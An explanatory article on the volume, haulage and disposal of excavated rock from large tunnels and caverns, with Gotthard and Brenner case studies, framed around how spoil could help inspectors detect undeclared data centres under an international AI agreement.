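# Disposal of Excavated Rock from Large Tunnels and Caverns

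## How solid rock becomes a heap, and how many trips it takes

Spoil, which tunnellers also call muck, is the rock or earth that engineers dig out to make a tunnel, shaft or cavern. It takes up more space than the hole it came from, because broken rock is bulkier than solid rock. Contractors heap it near the portal (the surface entrance of a tunnel), fill valleys, lakes or old pits with it, send it to many separate sites, or crush and grade it into aggregate for concrete, road bases and fill.

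Excavated rock might help reveal data centres hidden in breach of an international agreement on AI. Such an agreement might require states to declare their large data centres, and a state that wanted to hide one could put it inside a mountain, where it would first have to dig the space. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes detecting undeclared facilities, or "dark compute", as a critical challenge for these agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes satellite images and site inspections, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes geophysical sensing of underground construction. The usefulness of spoil as a further clue depends on how much of it there is, how it leaves the site and what an inspector could still find years later.

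### In-situ, loose and placed volume

Rock has a different volume at each stage of excavation and disposal. Its in-situ volume, which contractors also call bank volume, is the space it filled before it was dug, and equals the volume of the hole. Its loose volume is the space the broken pieces take up in a truck or a fresh heap. Its placed volume is the space they take up after machines have spread and compacted them at the final site.

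Broken rock needs more space because the pieces no longer fit together. The amount of rock stays the same and the extra volume is air. The swell factor, or bulking factor, is the percentage by which the volume grows. In Caterpillar's *Swell & Void Percentage, Load Factors*, a reference page from the maker of earthmoving machines, a swell of 60% corresponds to 37.5% voids, so more than a third of such a heap is empty space. The general relation is:

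void share = swell ÷ (1 + swell)

Rollers push out some of that air by working small fragments into the gaps between big ones, but hard rock stays bulkier than it was in the ground however well a contractor compacts it. Soil can end up taking less space than it did in the ground. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Production Estimations* (2014), a lesson plan for engineer equipment officers, lists one cubic yard of loam in the ground as 1.25 cubic yards loose and 0.90 compacted. The same table lists one cubic yard of blasted rock, also measured in the ground, as 1.50 cubic yards loose and 1.30 compacted.

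Other sources give a higher figure for placed rock. Softree's *Expansion and Compaction* (2021), a guide for users of road-design software, includes a worked example in which solid rock swells to 1.5 times its original volume and then settles to 1.4 times. *Portsmouth Bypass Phase 1 Earthwork Factors* (Voegele, 2008), a consultant's memo for an Ohio road, reproduces a US federal highway table with separate entries for loose rock and rock in an embankment.

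| Rock (in-situ volume = 1) | Loose | Placed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blasted rock | 1.50 | 1.30 | U.S. Marine Corps |
| Solid rock | 1.50 | 1.40 | Softree |
| Limestone | 1.63 | 1.36 | Voegele |
| Granite | 1.72 | 1.43 | Voegele |

Voegele's memo departs from the federal figures for the thick sandstone and limestone beds along the Ohio road, recommending a placed volume only 20% above the in-situ volume. The West Virginia highway directive attached to the memo uses 15%. Both figures are for sedimentary rock from open road cuts, so they may not carry over to granite from a deep cavern. Still, competent engineers working from similar tables arrive at factors between 1.15 and 1.43.

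### Why the figures for granite disagree

The British Geological Survey's *User guide for 'BGS Civils'* (Entwisle, Lee and Lawley, 2015) gives the fullest set of figures for loose volume, sorting the ground into five classes. Sand, gravel and soft clay swell by 5 to 20%, firmer clays and peat by 20 to 40%, and weaker rocks by 40 to 55%. Medium strong rock, which breaks into blocks of various sizes and shapes, swells by 50 to 65%. Strong rock that breaks into generally blocky pieces swells by more than 65%. The top two classes are the relevant ones for a large cavern, which needs good rock around it to stay open.

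The figures vary widely within those classes. For granite, Entwisle and colleagues cite three older references, which give 50 to 86%, 75 to 80% and 72%. They also list 50 to 80% for igneous rocks in general. *Bulking Factors for Expansion of Common Rock Materials*, from the Australasian mining institute AusIMM, lists 75% for granite. The Marine Corps gives 50% for all blasted rock.

Some of this spread probably reflects real differences in how granite breaks. Granite that has many natural cracks or is heavily blasted breaks into a mixture of large and small pieces, and the small ones fill the gaps. Granite with few cracks, blasted more lightly, breaks into blocks of similar size, with few small pieces to fit between them. Rock just tipped into a truck also lies looser than the same rock after months in a heap, and the tables do not record when each measurement was made.

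The agreement between tables is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them may go back to a single set of measurements. The federal table in Voegele's memo cites a November 1958 issue of *Western Construction*, yet its swell values for andesite, basalt, breccia, gneiss and limestone match, to the percentage point, those that Entwisle and colleagues take from a 1981 handbook. A note under the federal table allows the factors to vary by ±33%, so granite's 72% could be anything from 48 to 96%. Even so, in a survey of 26 state transport departments for the Wisconsin Department of Transportation, fewer than half consistently adjusted their design factors to match data from finished projects.

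A swell of 60% is a reasonable planning value for hard rock in general, though somewhat low for massive granite. Knowing the loose volume to within a few per cent requires measuring the swell of the rock in question.

### A worked example

Three formulas turn a hole into a haulage job:

loose volume = in-situ volume × (1 + swell)

mass = in-situ volume × density

loads = mass ÷ payload

Density refers here to the solid rock, and payload is the weight one vehicle carries. Each load requires two vehicle movements, one full and one empty.

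This section uses the example of a 500,000 m³ underground complex in rock with a density of 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre. That is close to the size of Hyper-Kamiokande, a neutrino observatory about 600 m underground in Japan. *Excavation of a 69-m diameter and 94-m high cavern* (Asaoka, Tanaka et al., 2026) reports that the observatory's main cavern has a volume of 321,000 m³, and that access tunnels and side caverns bring the total excavation to 479,000 m³. An estimate based on the main cavern alone would therefore have missed about a third of the rock.

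The example assumes 1,000 working days, trucks that carry 27 tonnes and trains that carry 1,350 tonnes. These are round numbers, chosen to make the sums easy to redo.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 500,000 m³ × 2.7 t/m³ | 1.35 million t |
| Loose volume at 60% swell | 500,000 m³ × 1.6 | 800,000 m³ |
| Placed volume at 1.3 times in situ | 500,000 m³ × 1.3 | 650,000 m³ |
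| Truckloads | 1,350,000 t ÷ 27 t | 50,000 |
| Truck movements per in-situ m³ | 100,000 ÷ 500,000 | 0.2 |
| Trainloads | 1,350,000 t ÷ 1,350 t | 1,000 |
| Train movements per in-situ m³ | 2,000 ÷ 500,000 | 0.004 |
| Area covered at 10 m deep | 650,000 m³ ÷ 10 m | 6.5 hectares |

Each truck carries rock that occupied 10 m³ before excavation. Spread over 1,000 working days, the job requires 50 truckloads or one trainload a day. If the gate were open ten hours a day, a truck would go in or out every six minutes. The figures for Hyper-Kamiokande are similar. Its excavation ran from May 2021 to July 2025, and at 27 tonnes a load its rock would have filled about 48,000 trucks, or 31 per calendar day.

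That is light traffic by the standards of a big city tunnel. *Muck Utilization in the Urban Transportation Tunneling Process* (Liu, Gifford and colleagues, 1977), a report for the US Department of Transportation, describes New York's City Tunnel No. 3, a water tunnel with about 2 million cubic yards of solid rock to remove. Getting rid of several thousand cubic yards meant loading a truck every three or four minutes. Permits confined the trucks to the hours between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., so a full night at that rate would have meant 150 to 200 truckloads. The shaft sites had room for only one or two days' output, so if the trucks stopped, the digging soon had to stop too. With so little storage, the number of loaded trucks is also a fair running measure of how fast the tunnel is being dug.

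If the swell is 50% instead of 60%, the loose volume falls to 750,000 m³; at 80% it rises to 900,000 m³. The number of truckloads stays at 50,000 in both cases because swell does not change the rock's mass. Payload affects the number of loads much more than density does. Trucks carrying 20 tonnes would need 67,500 loads and trucks carrying 40 tonnes would need 33,750, while varying the granite's density between 2.6 and 2.8 tonnes per cubic metre changes the mass by only 4% either way. Finishing the original 50,000 loads in 500 days would require 100 a day. The same fill would cover 65 hectares at a depth of 1 m and a little over 3 hectares at 20 m.

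### Weight, volume and the rock balance

The truckload figure holds only if trucks reach their weight limit before they are full, which they usually do with rock. According to AusIMM's figures, granite weighs 2.72 tonnes per cubic metre in place and 1.55 after excavation, so 27 tonnes of excavated granite fills about 17 m³. A truck with a larger body than that reaches its legal weight limit before it is full.

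Whether a vehicle runs out of space or reaches its weight limit first depends on the density of the material. The 621G scraper in the Marine Corps lesson plan, a self-loading earthmover, holds 22 loose cubic yards when heaped and has a rated load of 52,800 pounds. A heaped load of dry loam, at 2,200 pounds per cubic yard, weighs 48,400 pounds, so the scraper runs out of space first. A heaped load of broken granite, at the 2,640 pounds per cubic yard in the federal table, would weigh about 58,000 pounds, 10 percent over the rated load.

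Softree advises road designers to judge trucking from the loose volume. That is right for light material or small truck bodies. At 60% swell, a 14 m³ truck body would be full with less than 24 tonnes of rock, and the example would need about 57,000 loads, or about 64,000 at 80% swell. A fuller rule is to calculate the number of loads by weight and by loose volume, and use the larger number.

The same distinction affects a rock balance, which compares the rock that has left a site with the volume of the declared excavation. If inspectors survey a compacted fill and find 650,000 m³, the federal placed factor for granite, 1.43, implies a hole of about 455,000 m³, while West Virginia's 1.15 implies about 565,000 m³. The difference, 110,000 m³, is larger than the whole cavern of Super-Kamiokande, Hyper-Kamiokande's predecessor, which Asaoka and colleagues put at 69,000 m³. The range mixes rock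 types, and inspectors who knew the rock could narrow it, but surveying a heap is still a poor way to detect a modest hidden hall. Weighing the rock gives a closer estimate. A mass of 1.35 million tonnes, at densities between 2.6 and 2.8 t/m³, implies a hole of 482,000 to 519,000 m³, and rock samples from the site would narrow that range further.

### Blasted rock and bored rock

Engineers dig hard rock in two main ways, which produce different-looking spoil. In drill and blast, a crew drills holes into the rock face, loads them with explosive, fires them, clears the fumes, hauls out the broken rock and supports the new roof, then starts again. Liu and colleagues describe a typical small round in which the crew charges 36 holes, each 12.5 feet deep, and leaves two more empty in the middle. The first charges blow out the rock around the empty holes, and the later ones, fired fractions of a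 second apart, break the rest towards that gap. The round yields 47 cubic yards of solid rock, or three to four loads for a 27-tonne truck.

Fragment size depends on the spacing of the holes, the amount and type of explosive, the delays between charges and the natural cracks in the rock. Liu and colleagues knew of no theory that predicts fragment size, and contractors relied on test blasts. Blasted spoil ranges from boulders down to silt, and on one Washington Metro contract it included blocks two feet across.

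A tunnel boring machine instead presses a rotating head of steel cutters against the face. Each cutter follows its own circular groove, and the rock between neighbouring grooves breaks off in chips, so the groove spacing largely controls the chip size. In the samples that Liu and colleagues compared, the largest pieces were usually thin, flat and under 5 inches (13 cm), mixed with gravel, sand and up to about 15% silt. *Utilizing Tunnel Boring Machine (TBM)-Crushed Limestone as a Construction Material* also finds that fine fragments dominate bored limestone. Such a mixture should pack more tightly than blasted blocks, so the swell factors for blocky rock probably overstate its loose volume.

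The shape of the pieces affects what a contractor can do with them. The Washington contract began with blasting and then switched to a boring machine. The blasted rock went straight into Rock Creek as bank protection after a hurricane. The bored rock passed its early tests as backfill but failed later ones after the machine reached different ground, so the contractor sent it to a gravel pit. There the flat chips made a poor road surface until the operator crushed them to about an inch and a half or less. Newer research also examines how to reuse tunnel rock. *Research on recycling value grading and real-time perception of rock debris* grades the debris from a boring machine in Shenzhen by its share of needle-like or flattened particles, its mud content and how easily it crushes. *Utilization of Tunnel Muck-Derived Recycled Granite Aggregates in Surface-Layer Asphalt Mixtures* describes making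 asphalt aggregate from the granite of a nearly 15 km blasted rail tunnel in central China.

The shape of the pieces could also help identify where a heap came from. Quarries blast rock too, so blasted spoil can pass for quarry stone, but a large deposit of flat chips and fines points to a boring machine. Tunnel spoil also contains rubbish from the works. In the Washington case, the rock sent to the gravel pit contained rock bolts, machine parts and tools, and the pit's operator had to install an electromagnet after steel damaged the crushers. Crushing and sorting remove both the original shapes and the rubbish.

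A boring machine cuts a round hole of one width, which suits a tunnel better than a large hall. The crews at Hyper-Kamiokande used explosives to dig the main cavern, though they bored a narrow vertical shaft through its lower part. They excavated that part downward in steps of 3 to 4 m, dropped the broken rock down the shaft and loaded it into dump trucks at the bottom. Digging wide halls for a data centre would very likely produce blasted rock, which looks like quarry stone. Digging a set of parallel tunnels for one could produce either blasted or bored rock.

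### Disposal routes and their marks

Builders can do four things with the excavated rock. They can heap it, usually close by to save on haulage, or use it to fill a valley, a lake or an old pit. They can also disperse it among many separate sites so that no single large deposit forms, or reuse it in a product such as concrete aggregate. The International Tunnelling Association's *Handling, Treatment and Disposal of Tunnel Spoil Materials* draws on information from 59 projects, and the Taiwanese cases alone include use in aggregate, earthworks, shore protection and land reclamation.

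Projects often combine routes. The New York contractor began by dumping rock at sea, then added trucks because storms and fog held up the barges. Rock went to a quarry stockpile, to landfill in the New Jersey meadows, to the extension of Battery Park in Manhattan and under two apartment blocks in Yonkers. The contractor used several sites because no single one could take all the rock and the price of fill kept changing, not to hide anything. The cost of trucking kept most of the sites within about 20 miles of the shafts.

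During construction, the most visible signs of the work are the trucks, trains, barges and conveyors, and the yard that serves them. Abe and Tanaka (2024), in *Hyper-Kamiokande construction status and prospects*, describe a yard of about 10,000 m² in front of the portal, with a temporary rock store, a concrete plant and a water treatment plant. The yard took about six months to prepare, and the builders rerouted a public road to keep construction traffic separate from public traffic. If all the loose rock had stayed in the yard, it would have been more than 70 m deep.

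Some sites can avoid most of this traffic. For DUNE, a neutrino experiment in South Dakota, a conveyor delivered almost 800,000 US tons of rock from caverns a mile underground to the Open Cut, a former mining area on the surface, according to Fermilab, the laboratory that hosts the experiment. That rock would fill about 27,000 trucks carrying 27 tonnes each, but a count of vehicles on local roads would have missed it. Where trucks are used, the traffic ends when the digging does, so an observer who arrives a year later has to look for other evidence.

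A lasting mark is a trace of disposal that an inspector can still find, in the landscape or in records. Heaps and fills change the height of the ground, and removing one that covers 6.5 hectares to a depth of 10 m would take roughly another 50,000 truckloads. Dispersed rock forms smaller deposits that may each look like ordinary building work, and reused rock may leave no deposit.

Crossrail, a railway under London, expected to dig out 6 million tonnes of material, mostly clay, and to ship 4.5 million tonnes of it to a nature reserve at Wallasea Island. Davis and Mellings (2015) report in *The transport and beneficial re-use of Crossrail excavated material* that, to get its permit, the project had to show that the material suited the site and that it was bringing no more than the scheme needed. The project also worked out a moisture limit for each shipload of clay and kept a database of chemical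 tests to tell natural ground from industrial contamination. The trade magazine *Tunnels and Tunnelling* reports that practice elsewhere varies a good deal and that the tunnelling association's later study of spoil recommends global guidelines.

A state building in secret could skip the permits or falsify them. Commercial paperwork is harder to suppress because more people have copies. In the Washington case, the tunnel contractor paid its haulage firm for each ton removed, so the invoices would have recorded the mass directly, and no swell factor would be needed. A government that used its own soldiers and trucks would leave no such invoices.

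## The Gotthard tunnels: rock reused in concrete and placed in a lake

The Gotthard Base Tunnel is a 57 km railway tunnel under the Swiss Alps that opened in 2016. Its two parallel tubes, shafts, cross-passages and access tunnels have a total length of about 152 km. Lieb, Matsch and Weiss (proceedings of the Swiss Tunnel Congress, 2013) put the excavated rock at 28.2 million tonnes, about 21 times as much as the 500,000 m³ complex in the worked example would produce.

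AlpTransit Gotthard, the company that built the tunnel for the Swiss state, wanted to use as much of this rock as possible in concrete. It kept disposal out of the main tunnelling contracts and hired specialist firms for it. One of its supervisors told *Tunnels and Tunnelling* that a tunnelling contractor would treat disposal as a secondary job. The company moved the rock by rail, conveyor and boat rather than by truck, because the narrow valley floors had little room even for local roads.

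### From the rock face to the concrete plant

Sorting began inside the mountain, where crews judged whether the rock from each stretch was good enough for concrete. Conveyors then carried it out of the Erstfeld, Amsteg and southern Sedrun sections, and small trains carried it out of Bodio, Faido and northern Sedrun. The boring machines left chips up to 400 mm long, which the tunnelling contractors had to break down to 150 mm or less. They crushed the rock before loading it onto conveyors or after unloading it from trains.

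Outside the tunnels, a processing firm took over the rock. *Rohstoffe aus dem Berg* (2016), a leaflet from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), describes four gravel plants that crushed, sieved and rounded the rock and sorted it into six sizes. Washing gravel removes the finest particles and leaves a sludge. Laboratory staff tested the rock throughout. The finished sand and gravel went to concrete plants at the tunnel entrances and returned underground in the lining and in shotcrete, concrete that crews spray onto freshly cut rock.

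Space was so short that trains carried rock from Erstfeld to Amsteg for crushing and brought it back as aggregate. At Sedrun the builders had little choice but to reuse the rock. The only way in was through an access tunnel about 1,000 m long and two shafts about 800 m deep, and Lieb and colleagues judged it impossible to bring in a steady supply of gravel from outside.

### Why engineers had rejected bored rock

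Alexander Wyss, who works for a maker of processing machinery, writes that before the 1990s Swiss builders made concrete aggregate from only small amounts of tunnel rock, mostly blasted limestone (Swiss Tunnelling Society, *Swiss Tunnel Congress 2024*, 2024). The slides for the same talk (Wyss, 2024, in *Tunnelbau*) list the objections to bored rock in 1992. Engineers considered it too fine, too flat and too rich in mica, a mineral that splits into thin flakes. They also thought that sand made entirely from crushed rock would vary too much as the rock changed along the tunnel.

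Cédric Thalmann began a doctorate on the problem at ETH Zurich in 1992, funded by two Swiss railways. His research established two quick tests for use on site. In the point-load test, a hand pump squeezes a piece of rock between two metal tips until it breaks. In the crushability test, a steel blade spins in a rock sample for a set time. The wear on the blade measures how abrasive the rock is, and the change in grain size measures how easily it crushes. Both tests give results within hours, so site staff could decide where to send the rock during excavation.

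Rock with little layering had to reach 3.5 N/mm² in the point-load test, and clearly layered rock 2.5 N/mm². The crushability index could not exceed 70. Rock had to pass both tests because the result of one alone could be misleading. Leventina gneiss, a layered rock from the southern part of the route, reached 3.7 N/mm² under point load, but concrete made from it reached only 30.5 N/mm² because the pieces shattered too easily under impact. In another trial, weak layered pieces larger than 8 mm broke up in the concrete mixer. Wyss's rule of thumb is that rock that splits into slabs centimetres to decimetres thick usually passes, while rock that splits into thinner plates almost certainly fails.

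Even well-chosen rock had sharp corners after crushing. After a four-year research programme, AlpTransit installed machines nicknamed "Hurricanes", which tumbled the crushed stone in conical chambers until the corners wore off. To reduce the mica in fine sand at Sedrun, operators mixed the sand with water and a chemical that binds to mica, then stirred in air to make a foam. The mica stuck to the foam, and a paddle skimmed it off. Lieb and colleagues report that this halved the mica content and yielded almost 220,000 tonnes of usable sand in 6,253 operating hours.

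### The share reused and the share lost

Wyss's paper reproduces a chart that Lieb, who worked for AlpTransit, drew up in 2010. It divides 25 million tonnes of rock by destination.

| Destination | Share | Million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete aggregate for the tunnel | 29.0% | 7.25 |
| Aggregate for other users | 2.5% | 0.6 |
| Processing losses | 2.5% | 0.6 |
| Sludge from processing | 2.0% | 0.5 |
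| The project's own embankments | 19.6% | 4.9 |
| Fill for other projects | 14.0% | 3.5 |
| Deposits and land restoration | 30.0% | 7.5 |
| Special landfill for sludge from the digging | 0.4% | 0.1 |

About 9 million tonnes of the rock were suitable for concrete. The gravel plants turned 7.9 million tonnes of that into sand and gravel and lost the other 1.1 million, about one tonne in eight, in processing. The shares in the chart add up to its total reuse rate of 67.6% only if these processing losses count as reuse. Without them, the rate is 65.1%.

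Published accounts disagree about where several million tonnes of the rock went, even though the project was public and had a specialist disposal contract. *Tunnels and Tunnelling* reports that 22% went back into the tunnels, 24% went to disposal sites, about 1% was contaminated, and more than half left by train for outside users. Lieb's chart assigns outside users only 16.5%. The magazine may have counted some embankments as deliveries to others, but that would explain only about half of the gap. Lieb's chart is probably the better guide because its categories are more detailed and add up, though it dates from before the digging ended.

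Losses also depend on the ground. The contractor for the Champel tunnel in Geneva processed all the excavated material, which was loose river gravel. The tunnel needed about a third of it and a building-materials company used almost half, but 17% remained as filter cake, the fine mud left after pressing out the wash water.

A tunnel's concrete can use only part of the excavated rock, because the lining is thin compared with the hole. Implenia, the contractor at Sedrun, lists about 551,000 m³ of concrete and shotcrete there. At a typical 1.8 tonnes of aggregate per cubic metre, that would have used about 1 million tonnes of rock, a quarter of the 4 million tonnes that *Tunnels and Tunnelling* gives for Sedrun. Projects that also need a dam can use a larger share. At the Linth-Limmern power plant, 1 million of 1.7 million tonnes became aggregate, according to Thalmann's *The use of TBM spoil*.

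If the builders of the 500,000 m³ example put 22% of their rock back underground, they would still have to truck away about 1.05 million tonnes, in 39,000 loads instead of 50,000. They would also avoid about 11,000 incoming loads of gravel. A data centre in strong rock would probably need less concrete than a railway tunnel with a planned life of 100 years, so the reduction in truckloads would be smaller.

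### What the 13 million cubic metres measure

*Tunnels and Tunnelling* gives the volume of spoil from the base tunnel as 13.3 million m³, or about 25 million tonnes. *An exercise in patience* (2013), an article by the insurer Allianz, gives the amount of rock "excavated" as more than 13 million m³, which reads like the volume of the hole. But that much solid rock would have weighed about 36 million tonnes at 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, and the final figure of 28.2 million tonnes corresponds to a hole of only 10.4 million m³.

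The tunnel's dimensions fit the smaller volume better. Over 152 km, 10.4 million m³ implies an average diameter of 9.4 m, and 13.3 million m³ implies 10.6 m. Amberg Engineering's *AlpTransit, Gotthard Base Tunnel, Switzerland* (2017) gives the main tubes a diameter of 9 to 13 m. That range does not rule out the larger average, but the weight of the excavated rock does.

The 13.3 million m³ must therefore be broken rock, either loose or compacted. If the rock weighed 25 million tonnes, the swell was 44%, which is low for loose hard rock but plausible for bored chips and fines that pack tightly. If it weighed 28.2 million tonnes, the swell was 27%, close to the figure for compacted fill. The volume is more likely to be loose, because the magazine gives it alongside the 25 million tonnes.

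The two weights come from different stages of the work. *Materials management at the Gotthard Base Tunnel* (2009) gave a figure of 25 million tonnes while crews were still digging. TunnelTalk's *Final finish for Gotthard Baseline excavation* (2011) reported more than 28 million tonnes when the last load of rock came out.

These differences are large compared with the size of a hidden data centre. An analyst who took 13.3 million m³ as the volume of the hole would overstate it by 2.9 million m³, nearly six times the volume of the example complex. An analyst who used the older weight would miss 3.2 million tonnes, equal to 1.2 million m³ of solid rock.

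The figures for Sedrun are even further apart. Implenia gives an excavation volume of 3.7 million m³, which as solid rock would weigh about 10 million tonnes. *Tunnels and Tunnelling* reports that about 4 million tonnes came out of the shafts. Together, these figures imply a density of 1.1 tonnes per cubic metre, which is much too light even for loose granite or gneiss. One figure must be wrong, or they cover different works. A rock balance would need the original surveys and weighing records.

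### The second road tunnel

ASTRA, the Swiss federal roads office, is building a second tube for the Gotthard road tunnel. It will run for 16.9 km beside the existing one, with one boring machine working from Göschenen in the north and another from Airolo in the south. In a paper for the Swiss Tunnelling Society, Markus Inniger, an engineer on the project, sets out the disposal plan for 7.4 million tonnes of excavated rock, up from the 6.3 million given in ASTRA's *Die zweite Gotthard-Strassenröhre* (2017).

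| Destination (million tonnes) | 2017 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete aggregate | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Motorway cover and new landforms at Airolo | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Lake Uri | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Total, including a small amount for landfill | 6.3 | 7.4 |

The published weights and dimensions for the Gotthard agree. Oppliger (2025), in *Die zweite Röhre des Gotthard-Strassentunnels*, reports that the boring machine has a diameter of 12.3 m and a top speed of 190 m a week. At 2.7 tonnes of rock per cubic metre, the machine would excavate 8,700 tonnes a day at that speed. Implenia's *Sustainable use of excavated material at the Gotthard* gives the same daily maximum for the Göschenen machine. An inspector with access to the daily weights could therefore check how far the machine had advanced.

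Checking the whole project is harder. A tube 16.9 km long and 12.3 m wide accounts for about 5.4 million tonnes of rock. Most of the other 2 million comes from access tunnels, ventilation halls and working space. Implenia's *The second Gotthard Road Tunnel, a once-in-a-generation project* describes caverns that were dug to house concrete and segment plants because of the avalanche risk outside. Those 2 million tonnes represent about 730,000 m³ of solid rock, more than the example complex. An inspector who multiplied the tunnel's length by its cross-section would find an apparent surplus big enough for a hidden data centre, although the project is entirely open. A state with something to hide could also describe a computer hall as ventilation or storage space. A useful rock balance would therefore have to include every side chamber, and someone would have to visit the chambers to check how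 they are used.

The forecast also grew by 1.1 million tonnes between 2017 and 2024, or about 400,000 m³ of solid rock. An inspector comparing the finished tunnel with its first public plan could easily mistake such changes for concealment.

Most of the rock travels by conveyor and train. The Göschenen site can load ten trains a day, each carrying 950 tonnes, from ten silos that each hold 1,000 tonnes, which together is about one day's peak output. The stockpile there has room for 400,000 tonnes on 18,000 m², but rock from the access tunnel had already taken up three-quarters of it, because crews dug that tunnel before the disposal system was ready.

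Airolo has more room, with space for almost 2 million tonnes on 107,000 m². Spread evenly at a typical loose density, that much rock would stand about 11 m high. Some 1.1 million tonnes must be stored there until builders can use them to cover a stretch of the motorway, about a kilometre long according to the 2017 plan. The other 0.8 million will stay as the final surface of the storage areas. The builders chose the site so that part of the stockpile could become permanent ground.

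### Placing rock in Lake Uri

The river Reuss enters Lake Lucerne at its southern arm, Lake Uri. Engineers straightened the river from 1851, and a company began dredging gravel in 1905. The delta shrank because it was deprived of new sediment and dredging removed its bed. According to ASTRA, shorelines retreated by 200 to 300 m in places, and 24 hectares of reeds and wet meadow were lost. The dredging left channels 50 m deep.

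The canton of Uri began to rebuild the delta after voters approved a law in 1985 to protect it. According to *Reuss delta*, an article from the Swiss railway company SOB, the first group of islands consisted of debris from a flood in 1987. Between 2000 and 2007, contractors added 3.3 million tonnes of rock from road and rail tunnels, including about 2.5 million tonnes from the base tunnel. The rebuilt delta includes the Lorelei islands, which are open to bathers, and the Neptune islands, a nature reserve.

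The current filling began in October 2024. Trains bring rock from the second road tunnel to the port of Flüelen, where conveyors load it onto ships. A ship carries up to 450 tonnes to a pontoon every 15 minutes, and the crew lowers the rock to the lake bed. Flüelen can accept seven trains a day from Monday to Friday and four on Saturday, or about 37,000 tonnes a week. The 3.5 million tonnes from the tunnel will take about 3,700 trains and 7,800 shiploads. At that weekly rate, the lake could take all the rock from the example complex in about 36 weeks.

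*The Reuss Delta, where nature and the economy exist in harmony* (Herzog, 2024) reports that the work will create seven hectares of water no more than ten metres deep. It gives the volume of fill, which includes rock from a nearby road project, as 4.9 million cubic metres, while Bluewin's *The final stage of lake filling in Lake Uri begins* (2024) gives about 5 million tonnes. The tonnes figure must be right, because 4.9 million m³ spread over seven hectares would be 70 m thick, deeper than the dredged channels, while 5 million tonnes would make a layer of about 35 m.

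The islands and the new shoreline are easy to see. *Engineers facilitate the restoration of lake deltas* (Mosimann, 2024) shows official Swiss maps of the delta from 1937 and 2022 side by side. Such maps show that the land has changed, but not how thick the underwater fill is. To measure the current fill, whose top is up to ten metres below the surface, an inspector would need sonar surveys of the lake bed from before and after the work. Even then the volume would be uncertain, because the dredging company is still removing gravel from the same delta and the river keeps adding sediment. A state could hide a great deal of rock in a lake nobody had surveyed, but it could not hide the trains and ships while they were delivering it.

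The rock itself may be traceable. In a trial in spring 2023, about 100 trains brought 100,000 tonnes of gneiss and granite to the lake, according to Seeschüttung Urnersee's project notice *Startschuss für Probeschüttungen erfolgt* (2023). The Swiss Times' *Arsenic-containing rock from the Gotthard poured into the lake* (2024) reports that some of it contained raised levels of arsenic, which the cantonal authorities considered harmless to the environment. Unusual mineral content like this could link a fill to a particular stretch of tunnel if an inspector had samples from both. Another clue is rubbish from the works, which Thalmann says includes steel fibres, shotcrete, plastic and explosive cords.

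### What reuse leaves behind

The processing plant is easy to see while it stands. ASTRA's 2017 plan set aside 150,000 m² of working area at Göschenen and 250,000 m² at Airolo. Oppliger puts the cost of installing and later removing the rock-handling equipment at 109 million francs. The equipment took about two years to build and includes two gravel plants near Airolo that can produce 20,000 tonnes of aggregate a week. A gravel plant of that size beside a supposedly small tunnel would be good evidence of a larger excavation. But contractors will dismantle the Gotthard plants when the work ends, and about 29% of the working area at Airolo and 46% at Göschenen was paved or built on before they arrived.

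The rejected fines are harder to get rid of than the plant. Rock too weak for concrete can go into an embankment, but ASTRA does not allow even slightly polluted sludge in the lake or the new landforms. Under the 2017 plan, an estimated 100,000 tonnes of such sludge, rock and demolition waste would go to landfill. A secret project that made its own aggregate would have the same problem on a smaller scale, and a pond or pit full of freshly ground rock would be hard to explain without a quarry nearby.

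Reusing rock also creates records. Inniger explains that Swiss planning approval fixes the disposal routes, storage areas and transport conditions before work starts. The rock then passes from the tunnelling contractor to the disposal contractor and on to the railway, the shipping firm or the concrete plant, and each has its own reasons to count the loads. Less is recorded once the rock is in the ground. According to a leaflet for landfill owners in Uri, on abfall.ch, the canton's register of polluted sites leaves out deposits that contain only clean excavated rock, so an inspector who searched it for old tunnel spoil would miss most of it.

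The first Gotthard rail tunnel opened in 1882. Thalmann's slides include the caption "Spoil management 1882" but give no quantity or destination for the rock, and the engineers' accounts of the newer tunnels do not cover it either. The rock may still lie near the portals or under later construction, and finding it would require old maps and fieldwork.

By Lieb's count, 7.5 million tonnes of rock from the base tunnel were left after processing for deposits and land restoration. One deposit at Sedrun filled a small side valley and became a platform for housing. The largest refilled a pit at Biasca, where builders had extracted material for the Gotthard motorway. It restored the valley's old shape, so an inspector would need a map or photograph from before the filling to recognise the deposit. To carry rock to the pit without trucks, AlpTransit dug a separate tunnel through about 3 km of hillside,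 just wide enough for a conveyor belt.

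## The Brenner Base Tunnel: rock used to fill a valley

The Brenner Base Tunnel is a railway tunnel under construction between Innsbruck in Austria and Fortezza in Italy. It will be 64 km long, including its link to an older tunnel around Innsbruck. BBT SE, the company building it for the two countries, chose to put most of the rock from the Austrian side in the Padastertal, a narrow side valley near the village of Steinach. The spoil is changing the valley's shape, unlike the spoil at Biasca, which restored a Swiss valley to its earlier shape.

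The Tyrolean provincial government approved the deposit in its *Teilbescheid über die Erteilung der abfallwirtschaftsrechtlichen Genehmigung für die fünf Deponien* (2009). The permit allows about 7.7 million m³ of rock on 22.5 hectares. The deposit can be up to 1,385 m long, 410 m wide and 78 m deep, with an average depth of about 34 m. BBT SE's leaflet *Padastertal circular hiking trail* gives the capacity as 7.5 million m³. Rock from the 500,000 m³ example complex would fill 650,000 m³ once placed, about a twelfth of the deposit's capacity.

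### Why builders choose a valley near the portal

Haulage is the main reason for putting the rock in a nearby valley. According to BBT SE's brochure *The Brenner Base Tunnel*, each of the project's disposal sites lies next to an access tunnel so that conveyor belts can carry the rock there. At about 2.3 tonnes per cubic metre, the Padastertal deposit would weigh nearly 18 million tonnes. Moving that by road would take about 650,000 loads in 27-tonne trucks, or 260 every working day for the ten years that the permit first allowed.

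A deep valley also holds a lot of rock on little land. The same volume spread 10 m deep on flat ground would cover 77 hectares. A side valley can also be hard to see into. Christian Plössnig, the province's nature conservation expert, noted that people could see the lower end of the deposit well only from four houses, a stretch of motorway about 400 m long and the mountainsides opposite. That would help hide a deposit from passers-by, but not from satellites.

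### Moving the stream

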